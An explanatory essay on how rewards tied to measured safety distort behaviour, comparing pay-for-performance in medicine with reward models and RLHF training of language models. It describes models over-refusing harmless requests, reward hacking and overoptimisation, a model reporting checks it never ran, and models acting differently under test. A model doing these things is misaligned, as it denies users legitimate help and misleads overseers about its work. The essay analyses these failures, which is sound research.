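# How rewards tied to measured safety distort the behaviour they train

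## What it means to reward measured safety

A safety reward is a payment or training signal that rises with a measure of safety. Hospitals pay more when fewer surgical patients die, employers pay more when fewer injuries are recorded, and AI companies train language models with scores that penalize harmful answers or false statements. These measures can improve when safety does not, often because the people or models being scored have stopped taking hard cases.

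A heart surgeon whose bonus depends on how few of her patients die can lower her death rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients, including some whom an operation would have saved. This is a familiar worry about public report cards on heart surgeons.

A language model trained on a score for harmless answers may learn to handle dangerous requests with more care, or it may learn to decline anything that resembles one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reproduces a well-known case from 2023. A user asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program, and the model declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". That reply contains nothing harmful, so if the grader (the person, rule or model that scores responses) checks only for harm, it has no reason to lower the score. Lambert cautions against blaming the training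 method alone, since the developer's guidelines for the training data and the standing instructions given to the deployed model also shape such replies. He reports that they have become rarer.

Surgeon and model have both cut their coverage, the share of cases that they attempt.

### Goal, proxy and reward

The goal is what the designer of the reward scheme wants, such as patients who live longer or users who get good answers that harm no one. Hardly anyone can score a goal like that directly, or at least not soon enough to base a reward on it. So the designer picks a proxy, a quantity that someone can score, such as deaths within thirty days of surgery or a classifier's verdict on an answer. The reward is what the person or model receives for the proxy, whether money, a public rating or a number in a training run.

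A proxy is different from a reward, and a measure that works well as a proxy can work badly once a reward is tied to it. A hospital that counts deaths only for its own review has a proxy but no reward. Its surgeons gain little by refusing high-risk patients, so the count may track the quality of their work for years. Once the hospital starts paying surgeons based on the count, they can earn more by refusing those patients, and the count may stop tracking quality even though the hospital still calculates it the same way.

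A distortion is a change in behaviour that raises the proxy without serving the goal, or at its expense, whatever the motive. Some refusals do serve the goal, as when a surgeon declines to operate on a patient whom surgery would probably have killed, or a model declines to help with a poisoning. The death rate or harm score looks the same after a good refusal as after a bad one, so somebody has to check what happened to the people who were turned away.

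### Paying doctors by the point

In pay for performance, part of a provider's income depends on measured results. Since April 2004, Britain's National Health Service has run a large scheme of this kind for family doctors, the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF). The British Medical Association's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* describes it as a voluntary annual programme for practices in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

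The scheme consists of indicators. Each one is a percentage of some group of patients, and each carries a number of points and two thresholds. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) lists 437 points for clinical care and 145 for public health, and converts achievement into points by one formula:

$$\text{points earned} = \frac{\text{achievement} - \text{lower threshold}}{\text{upper threshold} - \text{lower threshold}} \times \text{points available}$$

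One indicator covers patients with high blood pressure who are 79 or younger and not moderately or severely frail. A practice's score is the percentage of these patients whose last reading in the past twelve months was 140/90 or lower. Points rise evenly from zero at 40% to the maximum of 38 at 85%, so a practice that reaches 70% earns 30/45 of the 38 points, or about 25.3. Jamie's article for fellow family doctors, *Making the most of QOF 2026/27*, values a point at £227.95, so the practice earns about £5,800 before adjustments for its size and for how common high blood pressure is among its patients. Each percentage point between 40% and 85% is worth a little over £190, and improvements below or above that range earn nothing extra.

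The goal here is fewer strokes and heart attacks, the proxy is the percentage of patients who meet the blood pressure target, and the reward is the money. NHS England acknowledges that the proxy differs from the goal, calling the same target an "intermediate outcome" in its rationale for a neighbouring indicator. For example, a patient whose upper reading falls from 190 to 145 has probably benefited a good deal but adds nothing to the score, while one whose reading falls from 142 to 139 counts in full.

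A second gap lies between the patient and the record. For most indicators, software collects the data from coded entries in patients' files, and achievement depends on what those files hold for 31 March (practices may leave some patients out of the count). For 2026/27 the scheme accepts only a new set of codes for one type of heart failure. Jamie advises practices to go back through old heart scans and recode them where appropriate, which "could be worth thousands of pounds". This is not improper, and accurate codes are useful in themselves, but a practice could earn the money without changing any prescriptions.

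### Training a language model on a score

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and so to each possible response. In reinforcement learning this rule for turning a prompt into probabilities is the policy, written π(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. Developers usually begin with a model that has already learned from a great deal of text, and then run a loop. In one common form it goes like this:

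1. The training program draws several responses to the same prompt from the current policy.
2. The grader gives each response a score.
3. The program subtracts the average score for that prompt from each response's own score.
4. It adjusts the model so that responses above the average become more probable and responses below it less probable, with a weight proportional to the difference, and moves on to other prompts.

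Suppose a user asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, and the grader scores only harmlessness. A flat refusal gets 1.0, a vague answer 0.9, a correct answer with a warning 0.8, and an answer with a dangerously wrong dose 0.1. The average is 0.7, so the differences from the average are +0.3, +0.2, +0.1 and −0.6. The update makes the wrong dose much less likely, as the designer intended, but the same update also reinforces the refusal with three times the weight it gives the correct answer.

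This can happen without anyone intending it. A practice manager reads the QOF rules and works out what will pay, but training requires no such foresight because the loop makes whatever scored well in the sample more probable. Doctors also answer to patients, colleagues and a licensing body. In the loop above, only the score acts on the policy, which is one reason developers usually add a second term.

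That term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. With the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where r is the score, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the price of drift. The second expectation is the KL divergence. It is zero while the policy matches the starting model, and it grows as the policy favours responses to which the starting model gave low probability. As Lambert notes, a higher penalty reduces the damage from chasing a flawed score, though training may then need more steps.

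The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, but not in which direction. This matters because the policy can often learn to refuse more without moving far. If the starting model refuses a certain question a fifth of the time, a policy that always refuses it, in the same words as before, adds only ln 5, or about 1.6, to the KL term for that prompt. A β small enough to let the model learn much may well allow that increase.

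### Where the score comes from

No one can write down a formula for many qualities, such as politeness or good judgement, so developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model outputs a number for any response, and training on that number is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rule-based or verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs code against a set of tests. Such a check applies the same standard every time, which a learned model may not, but it is still a proxy, because code can pass every test and fail on a case that the tests left out.

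Lambert says the reward model's score is at best correlated with how good the chatbot is, so he regards overoptimisation as unavoidable in RLHF. Overoptimisation means training on a proxy past the point where performance on the true goal stops improving and begins to fall. He illustrates it with a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preferences in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and used the second only as a check. The policy's scores rose on both for a while, but after about 150,000 training samples the gains on the first no longer carried over to the second.

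The second reward model is an example of a held-out measure, which is used only for checking and never enters the reward. It was a fairly weak check because both reward models were trained on the same pool of human judgements, so any flattery or false confidence that fooled the people in that pool could raise both scores. Users might have noticed a decline earlier than this check showed one.

### Goodhart, Campbell and reward hacking

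Social scientists described the general problem decades before anyone trained a chatbot. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

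The American psychologist Donald Campbell had been making a similar point since about 1969. His argument, now known as Campbell's law, is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will corrupt the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a force solves. Forces under pressure could raise the rate by not recording complaints they had not solved. In fieldwork that Campbell cited, Jerome Skolnick also found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and he believed that many of these confessions were false. The practice therefore distorted sentencing as well as the statistics. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

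For a safety reward, the more troubling half of Campbell's law is the second, that relying on a measure corrupts the process it monitors. If surgeons are judged by their death rates, a patient whom they all refuse may die, which is worse than a misleading statistic. Neither Campbell's law nor Goodhart's indicates how large the effect will be or how soon it will come. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) complain that people have used Goodhart's phrase so broadly that its meaning is perhaps ambiguous. They argue that relying too heavily on a metric fails in several distinct ways.

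Machine learning researchers use the term reward hacking in different ways. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they call the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and they proved that this almost never holds. If the designer allows every possible policy, including those that choose at random, then a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of those frequencies. When two directions differ, some change in policy always raises one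 expected reward and lowers the other. The theorem establishes that such a change exists, but not how likely training is to make it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The two rewards may still differ greatly in situations that the base policy seldom reaches, and a strong optimiser may reach those situations. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a much looser test that requires only a single action whose proxy reward greatly exceeds its true reward, so hacking can "occur" before any model has acted.

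Distortion is a broader notion than reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it. Suppose that training makes a model give far fewer dangerous answers but also refuse a tenth of harmless questions, and that its users are better off on balance. This is not reward hacking, because true reward has risen. The needless refusals are still a distortion, and a better reward might have avoided them, but a scheme can be worth having despite such distortions.

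Four kinds of distortion turn up among people and models alike, sometimes several at once.

| Distortion | Among people | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of what is unscored | A doctor completes the paid checks and skips the patient's own complaint | Answers score as safer and become less useful |
| Case selection | A surgeon turns away high-risk patients | The model refuses requests that it could have answered safely |
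| Crowding at a cut-off | A practice concentrates on patients just short of the target | Responses settle barely on the passing side of the grader's threshold |
| False records | A site manager leaves an injury out of the log | The model reports a check that it never ran |

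## Choosing what to measure

People can neglect unscored work without acting in bad faith. Suppose a family doctor has ten minutes with a patient who smokes and complains of headaches. If the practice earns points for recording that the patient smokes and nothing for finding the cause of a headache, each minute used to record the smoking leaves less time to investigate the headaches. The choice of measure therefore also influences what people do less of. In some jobs, this neglect does so much harm that it is best to offer a weak reward or none at all.

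### Paying for part of a job

The standard account of this problem is Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measured task discourages work on the others, because the worker gives up the bonus that time could have earned. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

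Suppose there is one measured task and one unmeasured task. If we ignore random noise in the measure, their formula for the best bonus comes down to

$$b = v_1 - c\,v_2$$

where v₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, v₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and c is the amount of unmeasured work that a unit of measured work displaces. Say an extra hour of test practice is worth 1 and displaces half an hour of class discussion, which is also worth 1 an hour. The best bonus is then 0.5, half of what the practice seems to be worth when considered alone. If discussion is worth 2 an hour, the best bonus is zero. Noise shrinks any positive bonus further, because it turns pay into a gamble and the employer has to compensate the worker for the risk. But c can also be negative. Careful notes may make the next consultation easier, for example, and then the best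 bonus (noise aside) is higher than v₁.

Suppose teachers will work a normal day for a flat salary and don't mind how they divide their time between tested and untested work. Suppose also that pupils gain nothing of value without the untested work. Even a tiny bonus for test scores would then lead teachers to spend the whole day on test practice. Holmström and Milgrom proved that a flat salary is best in such a case, even if the test measures its own subject perfectly. Few teachers are that indifferent, so a small bonus would probably shift only part of the day. Still, the result helps explain why employers often pay flat salaries even for jobs where they could measure much of the work. The same article also proposes giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another.

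### Measures that pay for the wrong work

Some measures reward work that does no good. George Baker analysed this problem in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) and *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). In the later paper, each kind of work has one effect on the employer's goal and another on the measure. Write the first set of effects as a vector f and the second as a vector g. The angle θ between them expresses how distorted the measure is. If there is no noise, and the cost of each kind of work is half the square of its amount, the best bonus is

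$$b = \frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta$$

and it achieves a fraction cos²θ of the gain that an undistorted measure would allow.

Suppose each unit of treatment at a clinic adds 1 to both patients' health and the score, while each unit of work on the coding of records adds 1 only to the score. The angle is 45 degrees, the best bonus is 0.5, and the clinic gets half of the possible gain. A bonus of 1, which would be right for an undistorted measure, leads staff to do so much recoding that its cost cancels the whole gain from better treatment.

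The angle differs from the correlation between measure and goal. A hospital's death count and the health of its district may move together for years because both depend on the age of the population. We can't tell from that correlation whether the extra work a bonus prompts would help patients. Baker's 1992 paper adds that workers often know better than their employer which efforts will change the measure on a given day. They will favour those efforts, and the employer benefits only to the extent that the efforts also serve the goal.

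Part of this theory doesn't apply to language models, because nobody has to compensate a model for risk, and random noise in its scores tends to average out over many thousands of sampled responses. Rewards can still misdirect effort, however. The closest equivalent to a weak bonus is a heavier KL penalty or a shorter training run, either of which keeps the policy close to the starting model. Whether that is wise depends on what the starting model already does well. A model trained only to predict text may have much less worth preserving than teachers on a flat salary, who bring professional training and an interest in their pupils.

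### A version for AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI systems whose graders score fewer qualities than their designers care about. They write w for the true value of a quality, r for its weight in the reward, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, for how far the reward drives behaviour. The goal itself drives the remainder. The system then behaves as though each quality had this effective weight:

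$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the grader scores quality } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

A quality's distortion index is its effective weight divided by its true weight. The index is 1 − λ for every unscored quality and higher for every scored one, because the reward adds to the scored quality's effective weight.

A short proof shows that unscored qualities lose out. A system that divides a fixed amount of effort as well as it can, given its effective weights, does so in such a way that a little more effort would bring the same return from every quality. Suppose an unscored quality, which has the lowest index, got more effort than it would under the ideal division. Every scored quality's weight has held up better, so each of them would also get more than its ideal amount. The total would then exceed the effort available, which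 is impossible.

Suppose two qualities are valued equally (w = 1), but the grader scores only the first, with r = 2 and λ = 0.5. The effective weights are then 1.5 and 0.5. Let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it, and let total effort be 1. The best split of effort is then proportional to the squares of the weights, or 2.25 to 0.25. The first two rows below show the result, and the last two relax one assumption each.

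| Case | Effort, scored / unscored | Scored quality | Unscored quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal division | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| With the reward | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| Reward also raises total effort to 1.25 | 1.125 / 0.125 | 1.06 | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| Unscored quality keeps a weight of 0.9 | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 1.37 |

A designer who watches only the score sees it rise by a third while total quality falls by a tenth.

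The result depends heavily on the fixed budget, but employees can work longer and hospitals can hire more staff. If the reward also makes people work 25% harder, total quality returns to its original level, though the unscored quality would need five times the original total effort to recover fully. Wang and Huang defend the assumption for AI by arguing that computation is always finite. That is true, but it doesn't establish that two qualities compete for computation. A refusal takes less computation than a careful answer. Training that rewards refusals crowds out answers because one reply can't both refuse and answer, not because effort is scarce.

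In Wang and Huang's model, each quality also depends only on the effort aimed at it. They concede that in reality some effort serves several qualities at once, but argue that this weakens the distortion without removing it. That seems right when the overlap is partial and total effort is fixed. If the reward also increases total effort, an unscored quality could end up better than before.

Using a single λ is harder to defend. Doctors may keep up some unpaid duties and neglect others, and the loss in the last row of the table is smaller because the unscored quality keeps more of its weight. Wang and Huang propose to estimate λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. That makes sense for an employee whose bonus can stop, but a trained model keeps its trained behaviour when nobody is scoring it, so the comparison would mostly show whether it acts differently under test.

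The theorem's baseline is also a problem. At λ = 0 the system already pursues the true goal perfectly, so within the model a reward can only do harm. Designers use rewards because the people or models they work with do not already pursue the goal perfectly. The theorem shows that behaviour under the reward falls short of an ideal, but not whether the reward made behaviour better or worse than it was before.

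Wang and Huang also misread their own index when they claim that a scored quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. If r in the example is changed from 2 to 0.5, the effective weights become 0.75 and 0.5. The scored quality then has an index of 0.75, yet its effort rises from 0.5 to 0.69. The division of effort depends only on how the indices compare with each other, because doubling every weight would leave it unchanged.

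A second theorem deals with AI agents that use tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and each pair may go wrong in its own way. Wang and Huang therefore argue that, as tools are added, the share of qualities being evaluated tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. This share gives every quality equal weight, though most of the 190 pairs may hardly matter. They also reject using one overall score for the finished task because, they say, a single number covers a single dimension. But by their own equations, a single number that added up all the qualities at their true values would cause no distortion.

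The paper reports no experiments, but its approach may still be useful. It suggests listing the qualities that matter, estimating how much each is worth, testing how strongly the reward model responds to each, and looking for mismatches. Similar mismatches occur when people are paid according to measures. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared payments under the QOF with the health benefit that researchers expected from 28 of its clinical indicators, and found no relationship between the two.

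### Care outside the payments

The QOF also allows a test of the theory's main prediction, that unpaid work suffers. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They followed 42 activities, 23 of which the scheme paid for. For each activity, they projected the trend from the three years ending in spring 2003 and compared the projection with what practices achieved in the first and third years of payment.

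In the first year, 22 of the 23 paid activities exceeded their projections. The largest gain, 38 percentage points, was in recording the smoking status of patients with a history of stroke or mini-stroke. Unpaid activities overall matched their projections that year. By the third year, unpaid measurement, such as blood tests, was 5.6% below its projection, and seven of its nine activities were significantly below theirs. Unpaid prescribing was also below its projection, though its results varied more. Most of the prescribing items concerned drugs that doctors should avoid giving, such as beta blockers for people with asthma, and the study suggests that a scheme focused on providing recommended care may have drawn attention away from avoiding dangerous treatments.

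Care that fell below its earlier trend usually did not get worse. For example, among patients with narrowed arteries in the legs and elsewhere, the share with a recent cholesterol test rose from 48% in the first year of payment to 54% in the third, below the 64% expected from the earlier trend.

The conclusion depends heavily on the projections, because the scheme began everywhere at once and left no unpaid practices for comparison. Improvement might have slowed even without the payments. Blood sugar testing in heart patients had nearly doubled in two years, to 53%, and was projected to reach 95.5% by the third year of payment, so the 86% that practices reached counts as a shortfall. Six of the paid activities also ended significantly below their projections, which a shift of effort towards paid work can't easily explain.

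Other evidence on this point is thin. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies but took their figures for care the scheme did not pay for from Doran's study alone. The median activity of this kind was level with its trend after one year and 1.9 points below it after three. They also found some "halo effects" in other studies, in which practices recorded risk factors better and gave more advice on stopping smoking for patients the scheme did not pay them to treat this way.

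Researchers call the neglect of unmeasured work tunnel vision. In *Incentivizing performance in health care*, Li and Evans (2022) found it to be among the most frequent harms in 41 papers on performance schemes. But in interviews with 147 people in and around Ontario's cancer and kidney services, the most prominent complaints included paperwork and low morale. People may find tunnel vision easier to write about than to notice in their own work, or it may be less common than the literature suggests.

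### A hospital scheme with effects in both directions

In October 2008 all 24 eligible hospital trusts in the north-west of England joined a scheme called Advancing Quality. It covered heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia and three planned operations, and scored hospitals mostly on whether they had carried out recommended steps of care. Bonuses in the first year were 2% or 4% of the income from these conditions.

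An early study, *Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England* (Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues, 2012), examined deaths within 30 days among patients with the three emergency conditions. Using difference-in-differences, it found that over 18 months the death rate fell by 0.88 percentage points more in the region than in the rest of England. *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies* repeated the analysis, but compared the region with a weighted mix of hospitals chosen to match its past record. The death rate fell by 0.45 points more in the region than in this comparison group, a difference that chance could explain.

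Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England*, extended the study by two years and covered 1.8 million admissions for eight conditions, three of them in the scheme. The advantage had gone, because deaths from the conditions in the scheme kept falling in the north-west but fell faster elsewhere. Deaths from the conditions outside the scheme fell more in the participating hospitals, the opposite of what we would expect if hospitals had a fixed amount of effort to divide between conditions. A statement on the study in Scoop's *Future of healthcare pay-for-performance schemes in doubt* raised the possibility of positive spillovers and called for research into their cause.

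One possible mechanism is learning. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* (Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) linked emergency patients who had any of 50 conditions not covered by the incentive scheme to the physicians who treated them. Among patients whose physicians had no exposure to the scheme, mortality rose by 0.32 percentage points relative to other regions. But mortality was 0.008 percentage points lower for each additional patient with a covered condition that a physician treated per quarter, so about forty such patients per quarter would offset the rise. Overall, mortality among patients with uncovered conditions increased slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

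Britteon and colleagues conclude that hospitals moved resources away from patients whose care earned no bonus, while physicians who worked under the scheme applied what they learned to all their patients. Earlier interviews had found that hospitals hired specialist nurses and reorganised how patients moved through their wards. If Britteon and colleagues are right, the harm fell mainly on patients whose doctors had little to do with the scheme, and an evaluator who visited only the teams earning bonuses would have seen the benefit but not the harm.

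These findings conflict in part. In the first 18 months, mortality for six unpaid conditions rose relative to both the rest of England and the synthetic control, but only the rise relative to the synthetic control was too large for chance to explain easily. In the longer study, patients with unpaid conditions did better. The studies covered different conditions and periods, and none settles the direction of the effect, but they do rule out a general law that people neglect whatever is unscored.

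### Scoring what was done or what happened

Advancing Quality mainly paid for process, meaning the steps staff carry out, such as giving a drug on arrival. An outcome measure scores what happens to the patient. Blood pressure control falls between the two.

Outcome measures are closer to the goal than process measures but noisier. A surgeon who operates on 100 patients a year with a true death rate of 3% will often see between one and five deaths by chance. Outcomes also depend on how sick the patients were, which gives surgeons a reason to choose healthier patients. Process measures are quicker to collect and more fully under the doctor's control, but a step can be easy to record and do little for the patient.

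The review by Ho and colleagues sorted the QOF's paid indicators in this way. The figures are median percentage-point differences from the earlier trend.

| Type of indicator | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Simple process, such as recording blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 |
| Complex process, such as diabetic eye screening | +24.3 | +10.1 |
| Treatment and vaccination | +3.8 | +3.2 |
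| Intermediate outcome, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 |

The small early gain in intermediate outcomes may overstate the real improvement. Under the QOF, a patient with no recorded reading counts as having missed the target, so a practice can raise its outcome score by recording more readings, even if nobody's blood pressure changes. Among outcomes less directly tied to the payments, hospital admissions that good primary care might prevent fell by about 8% relative to other admissions by the third year, though other programmes with the same aim may have contributed. Deaths from the conditions the scheme targeted did not fall faster than expected from a comparison with similar countries.

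Better records without better care also appeared in a randomised trial of bonuses for treating high blood pressure at 12 American veterans' hospitals. Hysong, SoRelle and colleagues (2017) interviewed 65 staff for *Reports of unintended consequences of financial incentives to improve management of hypertension*. One physician had been rechecking patients' blood pressure all along but writing the result where the data collectors did not look. "So now I know how to play the game," the physician said. The score for that doctor's patients had been too low, and it improved because the results were recorded differently. The trial overall found better blood pressure care, and the interviews raised fears of patient harm but did not establish any.

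A developer faces a similar choice when training a language model. Rewarding an answer for containing a warning or a citation is close to a process measure, while checking whether the answer is correct is closer to an outcome measure. Noise is a weaker argument against outcome measures here than in surgery, because training can sample far more responses than a surgeon has patients. The usual obstacle is that the developer can't observe the outcome. A training program can run code against tests, but it can't check whether medical advice later harmed the user.

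### Letting people pick their own measures

Some schemes avoid arguments over what to measure by letting the people being assessed decide. The Merit-based Incentive Payment System, which the American health insurance programme Medicare introduced in 2017, scores about 880,000 clinicians. For the quality part of the score, practices could choose any six of nearly 300 measures. Payment depends on how a practice compares with others on the same measure, so the easiest way to do well is to choose measures the practice is already good at.

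Roberts, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices*, studied this choice in an earlier Medicare scheme. Practices with at least 100 clinicians had to publish the results of a patient survey run by an outside firm, but they could decide each year whether the results would also count towards their pay. Among 301 such practices, ranked by their initial scores, 79% of the top fifth chose to have the results count in the first year, compared with 66% of the bottom fifth. Chance could explain that gap, and practices had not yet seen their results when they made that first decision. Two years later the figures were 96% and 68%, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain.

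We would expect the gap to widen if practices used their past scores to decide whether to let the survey count. But gaming was far from universal, since two-thirds of the worst performers still let it count. Some may not have bothered to work out the consequences, and others may have expected to improve. The pay formula combined many measures, so the gain from dropping one was uncertain. An AI developer that decided which safety tests to publish after seeing the results could judge the benefit more easily.

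Removing the choice of measures would make practices comparable, but it may not make them better. When Medicare began requiring large practices to publish their survey results, Roberts and colleagues found no improvement in patients' experience relative to smaller practices, which were exempt. The estimate was close to zero, though the margin of error was wide enough to include a moderate gain or loss.

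## Deciding which cases count

Even when doctors and clinics must all use the same measure, they often have some say over which patients it includes. A surgeon can decline to operate, a family practice can mark a patient as unsuitable for a target, and an addiction clinic can send an applicant elsewhere. Raising a score by changing which cases one takes on or counts is called case selection.

### What a surgeon gains by declining

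Suppose 100 patients come to a heart surgeon in a year. Ninety have a 1% risk of dying if she operates. The other ten have a 20% risk with surgery and a 40% risk without it. If she operates on everyone, we expect 0.9 deaths among the ninety and 2 among the ten, so her reported death rate is 2.9%. If she declines the ten, her reported rate falls to 1.0%, because it counts only the 0.9 deaths we expect from 90 operations. But we now expect four of the ten to die rather than two, so expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 2.9 to 4.9.

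The usual remedy is risk adjustment, which corrects a score for the difficulty of the cases behind it. An analyst estimates each patient's risk of death using factors such as age and other illnesses, then adds up these risks to get the number of deaths expected if an average surgeon had treated the same patients. The surgeon's score is her actual deaths divided by that number, so 1 is average and a higher score is worse. The table shows the score an average surgeon would get as the analyst's risk estimate for the ten hard patients varies.

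| Risk the analyst assigns to the hard patients | Score if she operates on all 100 | Score if she declines the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 2.9 / 2.9 = 1.00 | 0.9 / 0.9 = 1.00 |
| 10% (too low) | 2.9 / 1.9 = 1.53 | 0.9 / 0.9 = 1.00 |
| 30% (too high) | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 | 0.9 / 0.9 = 1.00 |

If the analyst estimates the ten patients' risk correctly, the surgeon gains nothing by declining to operate on them. If the analyst puts their risk at 10%, she looks about 50% worse than average if she operates on everyone, and she can return to average by turning the ten away. If the analyst puts it at 30%, she gains by operating on patients like these, perhaps including some who would be better off without surgery.

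Correct adjustment removes the surgeon's reason to decline the ten patients, but it gives her no reason to accept them. Her score is 1.00 either way, although operating saves two lives. Her reason to operate has to come from something other than the score, such as her fee or her conscience.

### Three reasons to avoid the sick

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why doctors might avoid sick patients even when a public report card adjusts for risk.

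Doctors know things about their patients that the analyst adjusting for risk does not. A database may record that a patient has diabetes but not how bad it is. Suppose a surgeon has ninety easy patients, each with a 1% risk of death, and ten hard patients. The analyst correctly puts the average risk for the hard patients at 20%, but the surgeon can tell that five of them have a 10% risk and five a 30% risk. If she operates on the easy patients and only the safer five hard ones, we expect 1.4 deaths, while the analyst expects 1.9. Her score would be 1.4 divided by 1.9, or about 0.74, which is much better than the average of 1. So a risk adjustment that is right on average can still reward surgeons for selecting safer patients.

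The second is that weak surgeons can conceal their lack of skill by taking only easy cases. A less skilled colleague might lose 1.1% of easy patients and 30% of hard ones. If he operates on all 100, his score is about 1.38. If he operates only on the easy ones, it is 1.1, and the gap between him and an average surgeon is about one death in eleven years, too small for any report card to detect. This works even if the analyst knows every patient's risk exactly. It depends on skill mattering more for sick patients, for which Dranove and colleagues have only circumstantial evidence. For instance, sick patients are more willing to travel and pay for a better hospital, which suggests that they have more to gain from one.

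The third reason is fear of a few bad results. A run of unlucky deaths could put a surgeon at the bottom of a published ranking and ruin her reputation, while an equally lucky run would help her much less. Treating sick patients makes her result depend more on luck. In the example, the ten hard patients add more variance to the difference between actual and expected deaths (1.6) than the ninety easy ones do (about 0.9).

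But how much this should worry her depends on the formula. When the score is the ratio of actual to expected deaths, the hard patients make it steadier, because they more than triple the number of expected deaths. The standard deviation of her score is about 0.54 if she operates on everyone and 1.05 if she declines the ten. A surgeon may still fear the next death, regardless of how it would affect her score.

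### Report cards on heart surgery

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania started publishing both in November 1992. The two states adjusted the figures for risk and used more clinical detail than other states did.

Early studies of New York's report cards, by Edward Hannan and colleagues in 1994 and Eric Peterson and colleagues in 1998, found large improvements. Peterson's group estimated that the report cards had cut the 30-day death rate by 0.7 percentage points. Other researchers found that badly rated hospitals had changed how they treated patients and that highly rated ones had gained market share.

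In a survey published in 1996, 63% of heart surgeons said that because of the report cards, they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients. Other surveys found that the report cards had little effect on anyone's decisions.

The New York studies followed patients who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues object that report cards may have changed which patients had surgery. If so, deaths after surgery could fall while deaths among people who needed it rose. They therefore followed elderly Medicare patients who entered hospital with a new heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Their data cover nearly the whole country from 1987 to 1994 and include about 1.77 million such patients. Surgeons have time to decline bypass patients because the operation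 is usually planned, but hospitals have little control over which heart attack patients they admit, since these patients arrive in an emergency and mostly stay at the first hospital they reach.

Dranove and colleagues compared how each outcome changed in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards began with how it changed in other states over the same years. They judged how ill patients were by how much hospitals had spent on them in the previous year. By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients as a whole did not become healthier, so a change in the population's health can't easily explain the shift.

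The next table gives the estimated effects on heart attack patients in the year after admission. The right-hand column covers sicker patients, meaning those who had also been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. The ranges come from different assumptions about when the New York report card began to have an effect. Angioplasty, an alternative to bypass surgery, widens a blocked artery from inside.

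| Within a year of the heart attack | All patients (percentage points) | Sicker patients (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.6 to +0.9 | about 0 |
| Angioplasty | −1.2 to −1.7, could be chance | −1.5 to −1.7 |
| Readmission for heart failure | +0.5 | +2.1 |
| Readmission for another heart attack | about 0 | +0.4 |
| Death | +0.45, borderline | +0.4 to +0.8, clear only at the upper end |

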